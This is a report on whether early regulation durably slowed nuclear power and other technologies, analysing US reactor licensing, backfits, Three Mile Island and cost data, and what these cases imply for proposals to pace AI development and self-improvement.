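# How regulation has set the pace of whole technologies, and what the cases imply for AI

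## What it means for rules to set a technology's pace

Governments regulate new technologies mainly to protect people from harm, but the rules can also change how fast a technology advances. Licences take time to get, safety requirements cost money, and bans stop experiments. Writers who think rules can hold a whole field back for decades usually cite one of four cases. In nuclear power, US regulators had to approve each reactor and kept adding safety requirements while utilities were building. In recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, scientists agreed in 1974 to halt some experiments until they understood the hazards better. In gene therapy, which treats disease by changing a patient's genes, regulators stopped trials after a volunteer died in 1999 and again after several children developed leukaemia. In drug development, companies have had to show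 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1962 that a new medicine is effective as well as safe before they can sell it in the US.

Some of these cases now serve as precedents for AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) chose nuclear technology and genetic engineering (along with the internet and encryption) largely because influential people already wanted to borrow from how governments had handled them. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others had called for a moratorium (an agreed or imposed halt to specified work) like the one in genetics. Vermeer concluded that no past technology is a perfect analogue for AI. Yet people often draw the stronger conclusion from these precedents that early rules can durably slow a field.

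### Measures of pace

Pace means how fast a technology advances on a stated measure, and people arguing about regulation tend to mix up four measures. Research output means discoveries, papers or experiments or, for AI, gains in what models can do. Time to first product is the time from the founding discovery to the first product a customer can buy or a patient can receive. Units deployed is the number of reactors running or medicines on sale. Unit cost is the cost of making one more unit.

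A rule can slow one of these and leave another alone. US nuclear construction went into a long hiatus after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, and as Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, recount, only two projects had broken ground since the 1990s. Yet they also rank US federal spending on nuclear research and development second among the member countries of the International Energy Agency. Rules about building sites do not reach into laboratories. (Spending is an input to research and not the output itself, and how much of the hiatus the rules caused is a separate matter, but building and research plainly came apart.)

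Over longer periods, the measures affect each other. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues in its summary of case studies, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, that limits on deployment also slowed nuclear development, because an industry that builds fewer plants has fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. The group is very unsure whether this holds for AI, where a company might develop a dangerous system while deploying little.

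Economists put a number on this kind of learning. They often assume that unit cost C falls with cumulative production x according to a power law:

C ∝ x^(−b)

Doubling x then multiplies cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling:

LR = 100(1 − 2^(−b))

At a learning rate of 10%, 2^(−b) is 0.9 and b is about 0.15. Three doublings of cumulative output, an eightfold increase, cut cost to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of its starting level. The learning rate is negative when cost rises. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate a rate of −115% for 107 US nuclear plants, meaning that each doubling multiplied cost by 2.15. Published projections had assumed rates between 1% and 10%.

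The formula measures learning by units produced, not years, so a rule that stops production also stops the learning. Suppose an industry with a 10% learning rate would have doubled its output three times, but a rule holds it to one doubling. Its product then costs 90% of the original price instead of 73%, nearly a quarter more than it would have, even if the rule adds nothing directly to the cost of any unit. A learning rate also doesn't show why costs changed, because it combines the effects of new rules, bigger plants and slower work on site in a single number.

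### How a rule slows a field

The simplest way for rules to set a technology's pace is a one-off delay, which postpones progress without changing its later rate. If a field stops for a year and then resumes at its old speed, every later result arrives a year late. This report later tests that idea against the recombinant DNA moratorium. In a small, voluntary example from AI, the company Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

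A wait per product is a review or trial period that every new product must pass through. Drug approval is the main test case. The effect of the wait depends on whether each product helps to build the next. Drug companies develop many candidates side by side, so the waits overlap. Each medicine arrives one wait late, but once the first few are through, the number reaching patients each year can return to its earlier level. When each product does help to build the next, the waits add up. The Straits Times describes a second Anthropic measure aimed at this situation, under which the company will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help make its successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days.

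Rules can also add a cost to each unit, whether a plant, a trial or a product. Nothing is forbidden, but buyers order less because the price is higher. Nuclear power is the case to examine here. Waits and costs are hard to separate, since a utility that waits two years for permission to switch on a finished reactor pays two more years of interest. Most studies of nuclear costs, including that of Eash-Gates and colleagues, use the overnight cost, which leaves out interest as if the plant were built in one night. A pure delay therefore hardly appears in their figures, however much it cost the owner.

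Finally, investor exit means that money and talent leave a field because its expected reward has fallen. This can begin before a regulator acts and continue after the regulator eases its restrictions. Gene therapy is the test case, but a difficult one, because the deaths and illnesses that prompted regulators to act also gave investors good reasons to leave on their own.

In economic theory, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a more direct instrument, a cap on how much a developer may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Unlike a fixed cap on the total level, this speed limit lets the developer scale further the next year. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that it gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how the developer learns about the dangers or how far the developer's interests depart from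 society's. The proof assumes that scaling is irreversible and that the regulator can see how far the developer has scaled. No regulator in the four historical cases directly capped the rate of progress, so those cases provide only indirect evidence about this idea.

### The claim in five premises

The argument from history to AI needs all of the following:

1. The rules came early, before the field had matured.
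2. The field slowed, on a stated measure.
3. The rules caused the slowing.
4. The slowing lasted.
5. The features that made the rules work exist for AI, or could exist.

The first four conditions must all hold in the same case. One field where the rules came early and another where the slowdown lasted are not together an example of early rules with lasting effect, though people often combine the precedents this way.

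The timing of rules affects what a case can show. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, cites David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) for the point that control has become costly and difficult by the time the need for it is apparent. The other half of Collingridge's dilemma is that early on, when control is easy, people know too little about the harms to know what to control. If the rules in a case came after companies had already invested and built plants, the case may show that rules can slow a field, but not that early rules do.

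The fourth premise can be false even when the third is true. Inputs keep improving during a halt, as instruments and computers get cheaper. A field that resumes with better inputs may go through catch-up growth, which is unusually fast progress that makes up some of the lost time. Writers on AI call the potential that builds up during a halt "overhang".

On the fifth, Vermeer finds that non-physical assets are far harder for governments to govern than physical ones. AI Impacts raises the same worry with an example: a half-built reactor is soon detected, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

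Part of the claim could be true even if the rest is not, and that part may be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on safety work. The case for a delay of that length doesn't require a precedent that lasted decades.

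### Estimating the pace without the rule

The third premise is about counterfactual pace, the pace a technology would have had without the rule in question. The rule's effect is the difference between that pace and the actual pace. This difference is easy to calculate in a model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of proposals to slow AI, computes a full-speed path with no regulation, then measures the delay at each milestone as the number of months by which a rule pushes it past its full-speed date. Nobody can observe the full-speed path of a real technology, so researchers have to estimate it, which they can do in four ways.

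A before-and-after comparison measures how far a field fell below its earlier trend after a rule was introduced. The typical error is to blame the rule for the effects of other changes that happened at about the same time. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists competition from natural gas and stagnant demand for electricity as two such changes for nuclear power. It also points out that US regulators licensed fourteen reactors in the wave of interest that began in the 2000s, but companies built only two. The other twelve had permission, though the cost of complying with the rules may still have counted against them.

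A comparison between countries uses a place with no rule, or a milder one, to estimate what would have happened without the rule. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* gathers costs for almost 60% of the nuclear plants built worldwide between 1950 and 2015 and finds stable or declining costs in Japan, India and South Korea. This is good evidence that rising reactor costs are not inevitable, but weaker evidence about the effect of rules, because the countries may also differ in wages, national policy or how often one firm repeats a design. The typical error is to attribute all of these differences to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently verified cost data from Japan and South Korea are largely missing. In research-heavy fields, comparisons can also understate a rule's effect, because scientists read each other's work and visit each other across borders,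 so caution in one country can slow work in another that never adopted the rule.

A third method compares products that a rule affects heavily with products it barely affects, within one country. A recession or a change in fashion among investors should affect both groups, so the comparison cancels it out. The usual mistake is to assume that the rule has no effect on the lightly regulated group. In a hypothetical case, companies would launch ten products a year of each kind without the rule. The rule restricts the first kind, so companies move four projects to the second, and launches become six and fourteen. Someone who took the difference between the groups as the rule's effect would conclude that it reduced launches by eight a year, when the first group lost four and the total didn't change.

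The last method uses cost accounts to break down a cost increase by cause. For one standard reactor type, Eash-Gates and colleagues split the plant's cost into 61 accounts and calculated each account's share of the total rise between 1976 and 1987. Indirect expenses such as office engineering, site supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase. The typical error is to treat what the money bought as the reason for spending it. A supervisor's extra hours may come from a new safety rule, from drawings that were not ready or from poor management. In 1988, the compilers of the underlying US government database listed all these kinds of causes, along with low morale among the workers. Where a new rule forced a redesign only because the builder had started before finishing the drawings, no percentage split between the two causes would mean much.

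### Why the question arises for AI

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that called for US support for an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to the letter, as quoted in Fortune (2026), the world currently lacks these tools. One of the central worries was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over meaningful parts of designing and training their own successors. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. Amodei had earlier compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed regulating it on the model of the US aviation authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause in AI development but calls for legal limits on the speed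 of self-improvement.

These writers are concerned with a takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, especially because AI does much of the research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives an example in which 1.5 years separate an AI that fully automates coding from one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan uses the same interval in a model and assumes that, with the same computing power, research runs ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

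With that much acceleration, the effect of a rule depends on when it applies and what it restricts. One of the AI Futures Project proposals would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This would slow research little in a slow takeoff, where a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, but a good deal in a fast takeoff, where the old model is far behind. A fixed limit on the computing power used for research would instead add most of its delay while capabilities are still relatively low.

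Whether such rules must exist beforehand is debatable. The group thinks the US government could impose some form of pacing today with little setup time, and that preparation would mainly make it cheaper and more effective. But the group's preferred scheme, which limits each company's risk as judged by outside assessors, needs more preparation, and the assessors must be competent. If the takeoff lasts eighteen months, a government that waits for the first milestone to start training assessors may not have them ready until after the second.

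## How nuclear licensing raised the cost and time of building reactors

US companies have needed a federal licence for every commercial reactor since the industry began. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private business and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry.

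The two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 the AEC considered an application for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned for a site about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert advisers found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the AEC let construction begin. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, before the review was complete, the AEC's chair had promised to attend the groundbreaking.

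### Two licences for each reactor

Under the 1954 Act, a utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. Walker (2004) explains in *Three Mile Island* that this two-step process let construction start before engineers had answered every technical question about operation.

The utility first sent the AEC its plans for the plant. The agency's staff reviewed them for safety, often asking for more information, and the independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed them again. A licensing board of one legal expert and two technical experts then held a public hearing, where opponents of the plant, known as interveners, could contest the application. If the board approved, the utility could build unless the commissioners decided to review the case themselves. When the plant was finished, the utility went through another full safety review,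 and often another hearing, to get its operating licence. By the late 1970s, each permit application also required environmental and antitrust reviews.

A utility with a construction permit therefore spent most of its money before it knew exactly which requirements the finished plant would have to meet. Anything the agency learned or decided in the meantime could become a condition of the second licence.

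This hardly mattered for a decade, because utilities ordered few reactors. Only six small, privately owned plants were supplying power by 1962. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to start a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and from 1966 utilities ordered reactors at their own financial risk.

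### Longer waits and more rules

The orders overwhelmed the AEC. Its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by half, and the new plants were much larger than those it had reviewed before. In *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), Cohen calculated how long utilities waited for a construction permit, by the year they applied.

| Year of application | Average wait (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Applications |
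|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 16 |
| 1967 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 25 |
| 1968 | 23.0 | 11.9 | 12 |
| 1969 | 28.4 | 11.1 | 11 |
| 1970 | 37.7 | 10.3 | 17 |
| 1971 | 34.5 | 21.6 | 12 |
| 1972 | 24.2 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 1973 | 26.8 | 11.1 | 24 |

The wait nearly tripled, from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to almost 38 for those filed in 1970 (later writers usually give 37). A July 1971 court ruling, described below, explains part of the peak, since nearly all the 1970 applications were still pending then. It can't explain the jump for 1968 applications, because the AEC had already decided most of them. The wait also became less predictable, as the standard deviations show.

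Cohen's study of licensing cases from 1966 to 1978 found that the main source of delay was the agency's own staff working through real questions about safety and the environment. Major challenges by opponents of nuclear power at hearings rose from one in 1966 to nine in 1970, but attempts to stall cases with procedural manoeuvres mostly failed.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1979 that each month's delay to a permit added about a third of 1% to the cost of a plant, and Cohen's fuller estimate was over two-thirds of 1%. At those rates, the 25 months added to the permit wait between 1966 and 1970 would have raised the cost of a plant by between 8% and 17%. However, Cohen also cites a RAND study that found permit time probably had no significant effect on cost. A longer wait also made a reactor a riskier purchase, even if the price stayed the same. The time to plan, build and start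 up a plant grew from about seven years in 1967 to ten or eleven by the end of the 1970s, so a utility had to guess its customers' demand for electricity a decade ahead.

These sums are small beside the total rise in cost. The Energy Information Administration's 1986 study, *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, covered plants that entered construction between 1966 and 1977. Adjusted for inflation, plants begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, including financing, and plants begun in 1974–75 cost about $3,100. Roughly three quarters of the increase came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment. The rest came from interest and other costs that grow with time, although interest rates below inflation in several of those years kept that share down. If regulation was a main cause of the increase, it must have raised costs mostly by changing what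 utilities built and how they built it, and much less by making them wait for permission.

The agency was issuing more instructions on what to build. Its regulatory guides tell companies which designs and construction practices it will accept. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites energy analyst Charles Komanoff's count of 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. A utility building a plant throughout that period would have seen 122 new guides, about 17 a year. The count doesn't show how demanding each guide was, and many would not have affected a given plant. But according to Komanoff, the changes often applied to plants under construction, and workers sometimes had to tear out finished work.

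The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the AEC, giving its promotional work to a new energy research agency and its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Critics of nuclear power thought an agency that promoted reactors could not be trusted to police them, while the industry hoped an independent regulator would restore public confidence and issue licences faster. Nearly all of the NRC's roughly two thousand staff came from the AEC's regulatory side, and the two-step licence did not change. The split removed a reason for leniency, but the number of guides was already growing before it.

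### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The first of two sharp changes came from a court. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to weigh environmental effects in its decisions. The AEC wrote rules that limited this duty, and opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland challenged them. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC. (Some later accounts attribute the ruling to the Supreme Court or date it to 1972.)

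The D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) rejected four of the AEC's limits:

- Licensing boards had to consider environmental effects even if nobody raised them at the hearing.
- The AEC could not exclude those issues from hearings it had announced before March 1971.
- It could not treat another agency's certificate, for example on water quality, as a substitute for its own weighing of costs and benefits.
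- Where a plant had a construction permit but no operating licence, the AEC had to consider changes to the plant immediately, without waiting for the owner to finish it.

The last point had the greatest effect on plants already being built. The judges reasoned that once a plant was complete, changing it would cost so much that the AEC would probably tolerate the environmental damage. They therefore told the agency to consider seriously a temporary halt to construction and the "backfitting" of new technology, so that changes could be made while they were still fairly cheap. Because the plants still had to pass a review for a second licence before they could operate, the court could intervene during construction and deny that its ruling was retroactive.

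The AEC now had to review the environmental effects of every plant that was operating, under construction or waiting for a permit. Pielke cites a count of 88 affected reactors. Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling added about two years to the licensing decisions then pending. Congress was worried about power shortages, so in 1972 it let the AEC issue temporary operating licences without an environmental review for about a year.

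Some of this delay was temporary and ended once the agency cleared its backlog. The rest was permanent, because every later plant needed its own environmental review. Cohen's figures are consistent with this, since the average wait fell after its peak but settled at about twice the 1966 level.

The effect on construction is harder to measure. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, reactors completed after the AEC had revised its rules took over two years longer to build, on average, and cost about 25% more than reactors completed before the ruling. This comparison also captures other changes from those years that the essay mentions, including new requirements for emergency cooling and for warm water released into rivers, as well as rising wages and material prices.

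### How a backfit raises cost

A backfit is a new safety requirement that the regulator applies to a plant already approved, under construction or operating. The Calvert Cliffs judges also used the word for environmental changes. For example, after a utility has installed the cables for a reactor's backup cooling beside its main cables, the regulator might require them to be farther apart so that one fire can't destroy both.

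Engineers first have to redesign the cable routes and recheck every wall, pipe and support that the new routes cross. Workers then remove the old cables and install new ones. Glenn Williams, who worked for two of the firms that designed US plants, calls this a triple loss in *Nuclear Plant Costs* (Davis, 2016), because the owner pays for the original work, its removal and its replacement. The replacement usually costs more than the original because workers have to install it out of sequence and around finished equipment.

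Meanwhile, the crews due to work in that part of the building have to wait or move elsewhere, and the owner still pays them, the supervisors and everyone else who keeps the site running. Inspectors check the new work, the owner has to document it, and one change often leads to others.

If the cables lie on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date, the whole plant opens late. The owner pays interest on its debt for longer and earns nothing from the plant in the meantime. The later the order comes, the more the delay costs, so a requirement that would be cheap to meet at the design stage can be ruinous when the building is nearly finished. At an interest rate of 10%, a six-month delay costs $5 million if the utility has already spent $100 million, and $40 million if it has spent $800 million.

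Even the prospect of backfits raised costs. In March 1968, three years before the Calvert Cliffs decision, the AEC reported that the cost of nuclear plants had risen by 15–20% in a year. One reason was that builders were setting aside more money for safety changes they expected the agency to demand in structures already well under construction. Some of the other causes, such as higher wages, affected every kind of power plant.

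Some rework had causes other than backfitting. Davis cites a study by Theodore Barry from the early 1970s in which regulatory requirements accounted for only about 12% of change notices. Many of the others resulted from failed inspections and poor coordination between contractors. But the 12% is a share of the notices, not of their cost, and Barry did the study before most of the growth in regulatory guides.

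### Three Mile Island and the plants caught in mid-construction

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, but a presidential commission criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety, and the agency changed its priorities.

The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It tightened operator training and emergency planning, and stationed two resident inspectors at every plant. It also adopted hundreds of new requirements for containment buildings, fire protection, backup cooling and shutdown systems. These applied to plants already running or under construction as well as to new ones. By 1987 the NRC was issuing eight times as many fines as in 1978. In a 1981 survey, utilities complained that new orders came so often that they distracted staff from running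 plants safely.

About a third of the US fleet was under construction at the time of the accident, according to the Breakthrough Institute. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the plants in this group that utilities eventually finished to plants completed before the accident. The later plants' median overnight cost was 2.8 times as high, and their median construction time was 2.2 times as long. Overnight cost excludes interest, and with interest included, the owners' costs rose by even more.

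Beaver Valley, a two-reactor station in Pennsylvania, shows the slowdown at a single site. Unit 1 received its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence in July 1976, just over six years later. Unit 2 received its permit in May 1974 and its licence in August 1987, more than thirteen years later. Unit 2 therefore took 2.2 times as long, the same ratio as the national median. It was in its fifth year when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and it needed more than eight further years, longer than Unit 1 had taken in total. Comparing two units at one station removes differences between sites, but not differences in the owners' finances or in demand for electricity, both of which led utilities to slow or cancel projects in these years.

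The factor of 2.8 excludes interest, so Pielke attributes it to rework and redesign. This is a slight overstatement, because overnight cost also includes the wages of workers who are waiting while construction is stalled. The two groups of plants would also have differed somewhat without the accident. Among plants begun in 1971, for example, those that took six years fall into the earlier group and those that took ten fall into the later one, so the later group contains more of the plants that were already going badly. The accident's effect is probably smaller than the ratios suggest, though it would be surprising if sorting alone could produce differences this large.

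The data are also disputed. In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accuse Lovering and colleagues of selecting data and masking the real cost of nuclear power. They also object to the use of early experimental and demonstration reactors. That objection probably matters more for Lovering and colleagues' claims about early cost declines and about other countries than for the jump in US costs after 1979.

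In its essay, the Breakthrough Institute argues that US costs rose in two steps, after Calvert Cliffs and after Three Mile Island. It contrasts this with the usual idea of a regulatory ratchet, in which rules gradually tighten and rarely loosen. The growth in regulatory guides between 1971 and 1978 suggests that both happened. The court ruling and the accident each forced a sudden revision, and the agency kept adding guidance in the years between.

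### "As low as reasonably achievable"

US regulations limit the radiation doses that workers and the public may receive, but they also require a plant's owner to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking into account the available technology and its cost. This requirement has no obvious stopping point. In practice it can mean thicker shielding, better filters or more elaborate procedures, even where doses are already below the limits.

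ALARA makes most sense if every dose does some harm, however small. Regulators generally assume that it does. Under the linear no-threshold model, the expected number of extra cancer deaths is proportional to the total dose:

extra deaths = k × (number of people) × (average dose)

A commonly used value of k is 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem (one person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person). The Breakthrough Institute cites an NRC estimate that the accident at Three Mile Island gave about 2 million people an average dose of about 2 millirem, or 0.002 rem. That totals 4,000 person-rem, for which the formula predicts two deaths. If radiation does no harm below some threshold, and these doses fall below it, the right number is zero.

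Epidemiological studies can't show which of the two is right. Hundreds of thousands of those 2 million people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect two more deaths. The Breakthrough Institute argues for relaxing the rules because the harm they prevent is too small to observe and may not exist. Defenders of the linear model reply that an undetectable harm can still be real, and that a regulator who doesn't know the risk at low doses should extend the line from high doses, where the evidence is much better. The disagreement matters for cost because, if there is a threshold, it is never reasonable to spend money reducing doses already below it, while under the linear model any further reduction has some value and regulators have to judge how much spending it justifies.

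How much ALARA requires plants to spend depends on what "reasonably" means. If a regulator compares the price of each measure with the harm it prevents, spending stops when further protection costs too much for what it achieves. If the regulator asks what the industry can afford, spending may never stop. The pro-nuclear blogger Devanney believes regulators do the latter, and that ALARA therefore inevitably pushes the cost of nuclear power up to that of its competitors, because any saving makes more protection affordable. But Devanney also concedes that no single regulation can be shown to have produced the high costs. ALARA could keep costs rising in this way, but without an estimate of what it added to the cost of particular plants, we can't tell how much of the actual rise it explains.

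### Early licences, late tightening

Nuclear power only partly fits the claim about early rules. Congress created the licence requirement in 1954, nine years before the Oyster Creek contract, but it did not prevent a boom. Utilities filed 81 applications between 1966 and 1970, and at the start of that period a permit took little more than a year. The environmental reviews, most of the regulatory guides and the requirements that followed Three Mile Island came later, when utilities had committed to dozens of plants. By the time of the accident, utilities had stopped ordering new plants.

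The early requirement still mattered because it made the later tightening easier to enforce. The regulator could order changes even at plants that already held an operating licence, as it did after Three Mile Island. At a half-built plant, it could also withhold the second licence until the plant met the rules in force when it was ready to start up. By then, the owner had spent too much to abandon the plant easily.

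## How much of the nuclear slowdown regulation caused

US reactors became several times more expensive as the rules tightened, and then utilities stopped ordering them. The timing doesn't prove that the rules were responsible, because demand for electricity, interest rates and the plants themselves were also changing. Researchers have measured nuclear power more thoroughly than the other three historical cases, so it offers the best chance of separating the effect of the rules from these other causes. It helps to ask separately why each plant cost more and why utilities stopped buying them.

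### What the cost accounts show

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated a learning rate of −115% for US plants, which means that the cost of a plant rises about tenfold when total capacity doubles three times. This average could hide savings if each design got cheaper with repetition while the industry kept moving to more complicated reactors. The researchers therefore looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed, the point after which an industry guideline predicts savings. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

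So the choice of reactor doesn't explain the rise. Rules could, and so could anything else that made later plants harder to build.

The cost accounts for 1976 to 1987 narrow this down a little. The reactor itself stayed the same, and 72% of the increase came from indirect expenses. Regulation caused some of that 72%, but indirect expenses also include payroll taxes and the cost of moving supervisors to the site, which grow whenever a job needs more labour, whatever the reason.

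The engineers who compiled the accounts put much of the blame on regulation. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) quotes their view that most of the increase came from "activities and practices related to meeting accountability type requirements". Their examples include regulatory reviews, inspections and testing, but also project control and design review, which a careful builder would do even without a regulator.

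### Where the 30% figure comes from

Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimate that safety compliance directly caused roughly 30% of a cost increase, but this figure describes only one building. The containment is the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its simple shape let the researchers take its dimensions from public drawings and model its direct cost per watt:

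C = Σ (V/Q) × (f × p + w/v)

V is the volume of the structure and Q is the plant's electrical output. For each material, f is its share of the volume, p is its price, w is the hourly wage and v is the volume a worker installs in an hour. The sum runs over steel, reinforcing bars and concrete.

Between 1976 and 1987, the design of the containment building stayed the same, and its cost rose mainly because the amount of material installed per hour of labor fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. Between 1987 and 2017, the main cause of the cost increase was a new Westinghouse design with a steel shell five times as thick.

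To explain why these variables changed, the researchers used patents, journal articles and engineering knowledge to assign each change to broader causes. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections that interrupted work, and about 30% to research and development, which includes redesigning the building. The remaining 40% or so came from a decline in workers' performance for other reasons, such as missing tools and low morale.

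The 30% figure doesn't apply to the whole plant, because the direct costs of the containment were only 3–4% of plant cost in 1976 and 1987. The true share could be higher, because safety was one aim of the redesign and constantly changing rules may have damaged morale. It could also be lower, because dividing the blame for slow work between inspectors and poor management takes a good deal of judgement. About 80% of the increase in the model came after 1987, long after utilities had stopped ordering reactors, so that part can't explain why they stopped.

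The speed of construction is more informative. Across US construction, the amount of material installed per hour fell by about 14% over the decades studied. In nuclear construction it fell five to six times as quickly, and it dropped suddenly between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. A general decline in the building trades can't account for the difference, and the timing points to the new safety requirements. But interviews with workers from the same period point to poor management as well. Workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews got in each other's way. New rules can cause overcrowding by forcing workers to redo a finished room, but they don't usually cause tools to be missing.

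### Different costs under the same rules

Nuclear plants that opened at the same time under the same regulator differed widely in cost, which suggests that regulation did not largely determine what a plant cost. Forsyth and colleagues compare two model plants from the government database, both of 1,144 megawatts and both entering service in 1987. The typical one cost $2.53 billion before interest and took 98 months to build. The other, which represents a small group of the cheapest plants, cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. The typical owner paid 74% more.

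Forsyth and colleagues then modelled who caused the difference, including the extra interest. They attribute 41% to the companies that designed the plant and managed its construction, 26% to construction contractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. They attribute only 13% of the delay to the regulator. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, rating the contractors' ability as medium instead of medium-high raises their share from 26% to 38%. The model also counts rework caused by incomplete designs as the regulator's responsibility, although builders sometimes chose to start with very little of the design finished.

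More importantly, the 22% is the regulator's share of the cost gap between a good project and a typical one. Both plants had to meet the rules of 1987, so any cost that those rules imposed on every builder appears in both totals and cancels out. The figure therefore leaves out most of what regulation may have added to the cost of both plants since the 1960s.

Other evidence suggests that management mattered a great deal. A 1986 Energy Information Administration study found that utilities managing their own construction had lower costs, which fell further with experience. Forsyth and colleagues put the saving at 35%, based on 67 reactors, 18 of which had owners who managed construction. Some of the saving probably arose because only capable utilities took on the job, but both groups of utilities answered to the same federal regulator.

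The Energy Information Administration also tried to estimate the effect of regulation, but nobody has a direct measure of how much regulation there is. Construction time was one of the best predictors of cost, though the agency warned that it stood in for several things the agency couldn't measure, including design changes, rework required by new rules and falling productivity. Those causes would have to be separated to determine how much of the cost was due to regulation.

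### Why utilities stopped ordering

US electricity consumption grew by about 7% a year from 1960 to the early 1970s, then slowed to about 3% a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Over the ten years it could take to plan and build a reactor, 7% growth nearly doubles demand, while 3% growth adds only a third. Utilities had ordered plants on the assumption that demand would keep growing at the earlier rate.

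Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?*, show how large the surplus became. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. This margin rose to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

Utilities were also finding it harder to raise money. Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which hurt reactor projects more than other power plants because reactors cost more and took longer to build. Interest made up about 65% of the total cost of nuclear plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with about 35% for those begun a decade earlier, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. These shares are presumably in the dollars of the time. After adjustment for inflation, interest explains much less of the rise in costs. Many utilities could raise money only by selling shares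 below book value, which hurt existing shareholders and gave managers a reason to cancel projects.

Utilities explained at the time why they cancelled reactors. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982, or 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. Many cancellations had several causes.

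| Reason the utility gave | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | about 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused permission | 6 |

Utilities cited lack of money as the only reason for five cancellations, but never cited federal regulation as the only reason for one. The Energy Information Administration judged that a difficult regulatory climate wasn't enough to justify cancelling a plant, but that it could create other reasons by making the plant slower and more expensive to build than a coal plant. The count of 37 may be too low, because some utilities that cited money or cheaper alternatives were partly responding to the cost of regulation. Or it may be too high, because it was easier for a utility to blame the government than its own forecasts.

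Over the same period, utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units, whose combined capacity was about a fifth that of the cancelled reactors. Slower demand and high interest rates affected these plants too, so something specific to nuclear power made it more vulnerable. That could have been regulation, but a plant that costs more and takes longer to build would suffer more from a recession even if its rules never changed. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of regulation.

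### Cancellations before Three Mile Island

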